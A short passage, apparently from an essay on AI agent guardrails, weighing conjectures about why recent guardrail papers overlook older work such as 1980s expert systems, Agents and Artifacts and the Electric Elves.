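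People may also have forgotten the older systems because formal rules took so much labour to write. Bădică and colleagues say that this kind of work held back the expert systems of the 1980s, whose builders had to collect knowledge from people by hand, and that Agents and Artifacts also took considerable engineering effort. Language models can now draft the rules, as they did for Soteria. There is good evidence that the work was laborious, but it is conjecture that this caused people to forget the older systems.

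Another conjecture is that early agents were too weak to need guardrails, so few companies built or maintained them. The Electric Elves are a counterexample, since their mistakes forced a redesign, but other research groups rarely learn from one group's failure.

A third conjecture is that teams hurrying to release coding agents have little time to read papers on planning from 1994. This might explain gaps in commercial harnesses, but it explains the five papers poorly. University researchers wrote most of them, and the only one written entirely at a company, Yu and colleagues' paper on NOMOS, is the one that cites Saltzer and Schroeder.
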